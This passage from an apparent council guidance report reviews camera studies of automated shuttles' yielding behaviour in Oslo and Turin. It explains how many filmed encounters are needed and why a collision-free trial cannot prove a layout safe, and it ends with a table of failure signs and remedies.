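De Ceunynck and colleagues put cameras about 6 metres above the ground at five places on the 1.2 km waterfront route of Oslo's two Navya shuttles. They filmed at intervals between 20 May and 1 November 2019, with a steward on board each shuttle. Two coders recorded several thousand encounters between the shuttles and all kinds of road users, including who was involved, what each did and whether the one who should have given way did so. For comparison, the researchers coded eight hours of encounters with human drivers at each of two places.

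| Who should have had priority | Shuttle yielded | Human drivers yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians crossing at a junction | 58 of 78 (74%) | 56 of 81 (69%) |
| Pedestrians crossing at the cruise terminal | 16 of 32 (50%) | 41 of 82 (50%) |
| Cyclists going straight on past a right turn | 38 of 61 (62%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The shuttle did about as poorly at crossings as the human drivers around it. But there were so few encounters that the comparisons could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more at the junction and nearly 30 at the terminal. De Ceunynck and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle should almost never break the rules, whatever human drivers do.

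At the two places that resembled a shared space, the shuttle travelled at no more than 10 km/h and 7 km/h respectively. Pedestrians who met it head-on moved aside in more than 90% of about 200 encounters, but it still slowed or stopped in around 40% of them because many people reacted late. When it came up behind people, they moved in 45 of 53 cases, and the rest mostly seemed not to have noticed it. The researchers thought that those who did not move when it was in front of them did not realise that it couldn't steer around them. Counting only how often people moved aside would have missed how often the shuttle had to slow or stop. Together, the results suggest that people needed to know sooner that it was coming and where its path ran.

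The researchers had hoped to use conflict measures such as time to collision, but at these speeds dangerous values were too rare to analyse. The coders found only 21 cases of aggressive or inconsiderate behaviour towards the shuttle, more of them in the square than anywhere else. They also saw few changes over the six months. However, the operator reported that one cyclist rode close past the shuttle almost every day for a while to make it stop, and none of this happened while the cameras were recording.

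De Ceunynck and colleagues cite a 2020 follow-up by other researchers at one of the junctions, which suggested that the shuttle had become better at yielding to cyclists. But it often yielded by braking hard, and sometimes the shuttle and the cyclist both stopped for each other. A council that counted only how often the shuttle yielded would have recorded an improvement and missed the new risk to passengers from hard braking.

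### Turin: a shuttle and human drivers at one crossing

Avignone and colleagues filmed a zebra crossing without signals near a hospital in Turin for three hours on each of eight afternoons, from a pole nearly 11 metres high. The site was an ordinary two-lane street, not a shared space, and the cameras covered only one lane. The shuttle was still in technical trials and carried no passengers. Software traced everyone's position and speed, but it did not recognise the shuttle, so the researchers had to label it by hand.

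| | Shuttle (33 encounters) | Human drivers (135 encounters) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to give way | 0% | 20% |
| Lowest time to collision, average | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Lowest time to collision, worst case | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Post-encroachment time, average | 7.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Pedestrian paused for over a second | 12% | 24% |

The difference in yielding is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence on severity is weaker. Some encounters with human drivers fell below the 1.5-second threshold for a serious conflict and none with the shuttle did, but the two sets of times to collision did not differ significantly overall. The curve the researchers fitted to the drivers' times puts roughly a tenth of their encounters below the threshold. At that rate, the shuttle would be expected to have about three serious conflicts in 33 encounters, and would have about a 3% chance of having none. This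 is a reason to think the shuttle was safer, but not a strong one.

The pedestrians' pauses are also hard to interpret. The 12% figure represents four people, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Avignone and colleagues think pedestrians were more confident in front of the shuttle because its behaviour was predictable, but the shuttle was also slower than the other traffic, which could have had the same effect.

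The long post-encroachment times show caution but also delay. After a pedestrian had cleared its path, the shuttle took 7.7 seconds on average to reach the same point, and in one case 22 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for human drivers. In a busy square, someone else may step out before the shuttle moves. The long times were mainly due to the shuttle's low speed and gentle acceleration, so the researchers suggest adjusting its settings.

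### How many encounters to film

Suppose a shuttle gives way in 50% of encounters, and a council wants to know whether this falls to 40% after it paints a lane. The number of encounters needed in each period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the answer is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 encounters before the change and as many after.

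| Fall in yielding | Encounters needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 91 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 |

The fixed cameras in Turin recorded about 1.4 shuttle encounters an hour, so recording 385 encounters would take about 280 hours. The camera on the shuttle in Trikala recorded about 22 an hour, so the same number would take less than 18 hours. Most councils will find it easier to film from the vehicle to collect enough encounters, and use a fixed camera at the one or two places that worry them.

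The formula assumes that each encounter is independent. If the same commuters appear repeatedly, their encounters are not independent, because each person tends to behave similarly each time. With three encounters per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the council needs 40% more encounters, or about 540 in each period.

### Why film without a collision does not show that a layout is safe

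If collisions happen at random at a steady rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This chance is 5% when *rT* is about 3, so *T* hours of film without a collision rule out only rates above about 3/*T*. The CityMobil2 film is 22 hours long, so the limit is 3/22 an hour, or about one collision every 7 hours.

One collision every 7 hours of shuttle driving would be unacceptable. If a dozen shuttles an hour each take 108 seconds to cross the street, twelve hours of service add up to about 4.3 hours of driving a day, so that rate would mean a collision roughly every two days. A film with no collisions could not rule that rate out. To be equally sure that a street has no more than one collision a year, a council would need three years of service without any.

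A short trial can therefore show that a layout is dangerous but not that it is safe. The council has to judge safety from conditions that make collisions unlikely or mild, such as low speeds and clear sight lines, and from conflicts, which are more frequent than collisions. It can also ask the operator for collision records from the same vehicle and software on other streets, where the total hours may be thousands of times greater, but those records are little help in assessing this street's blind corners.

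### Signs of failure and what to change

| What the council sees | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| People keep to the edges even when no vehicle is near | Too much other traffic, or a marked lane that looks like a road | Remove through traffic, or replace the strip with thin lines |
| The shuttle stops repeatedly for people with their backs to it | They don't know it is coming | A sound, or lights in the paving ahead of it |
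| The shuttle stops repeatedly for people who have seen it | They don't know where its path runs, or want to make it stop | Mark the path, or post a steward at busy times |
| The shuttle brakes hard at the same spot | Something hides people, or people stand just outside a line in the wrong place | Move the planter or the line, and lower the speed there |
| People wait although the shuttle is yielding | It slows too late to be noticed | Earlier, gentler braking |
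| The shuttle doesn't yield at a crossing | Its software or its map | A fixed stop there on every trip |
| Passengers board in the main walking line | The pick-up zone is in the wrong place | Move the zone to one side |
| Cyclists and scooter riders pass between a stopped shuttle and its passengers | They have more room on that side | Move the stop, or leave a clear route on the other side |
| Few blind or older people use the street | They can't find a safe edge or crossing, or have stopped coming | Walk the route with them, then add tactile paving or a signal crossing |

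At a stop in Oslo, De Ceunynck and colleagues saw all 52 scooter riders whose path was blocked by a stopped shuttle go past it. These riders were more likely than cyclists to pass on the right, where the shuttle's doors open.

People may avoid part of the space for opposite reasons, so the council should talk to them before it changes anything. If they keep out of a painted lane because they think it belongs to the shuttle, a stronger line will make the problem worse. If they keep to the edges because they can't tell where the shuttle goes, a clearer line may bring them back.

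It should also make one change at a time and repeat the same counts after each change. If it moves the bay, repaints the lane and lowers the speed in the same week, it will not know which change worked.

If the shuttle hits someone, or fails to stop at a tactile crossing where blind people rely on it to stop, the council should suspend the service without waiting for the next round of filming, and keep it suspended until the operator has found the cause. The council can insist on this more easily if its agreement with the operator already requires it.
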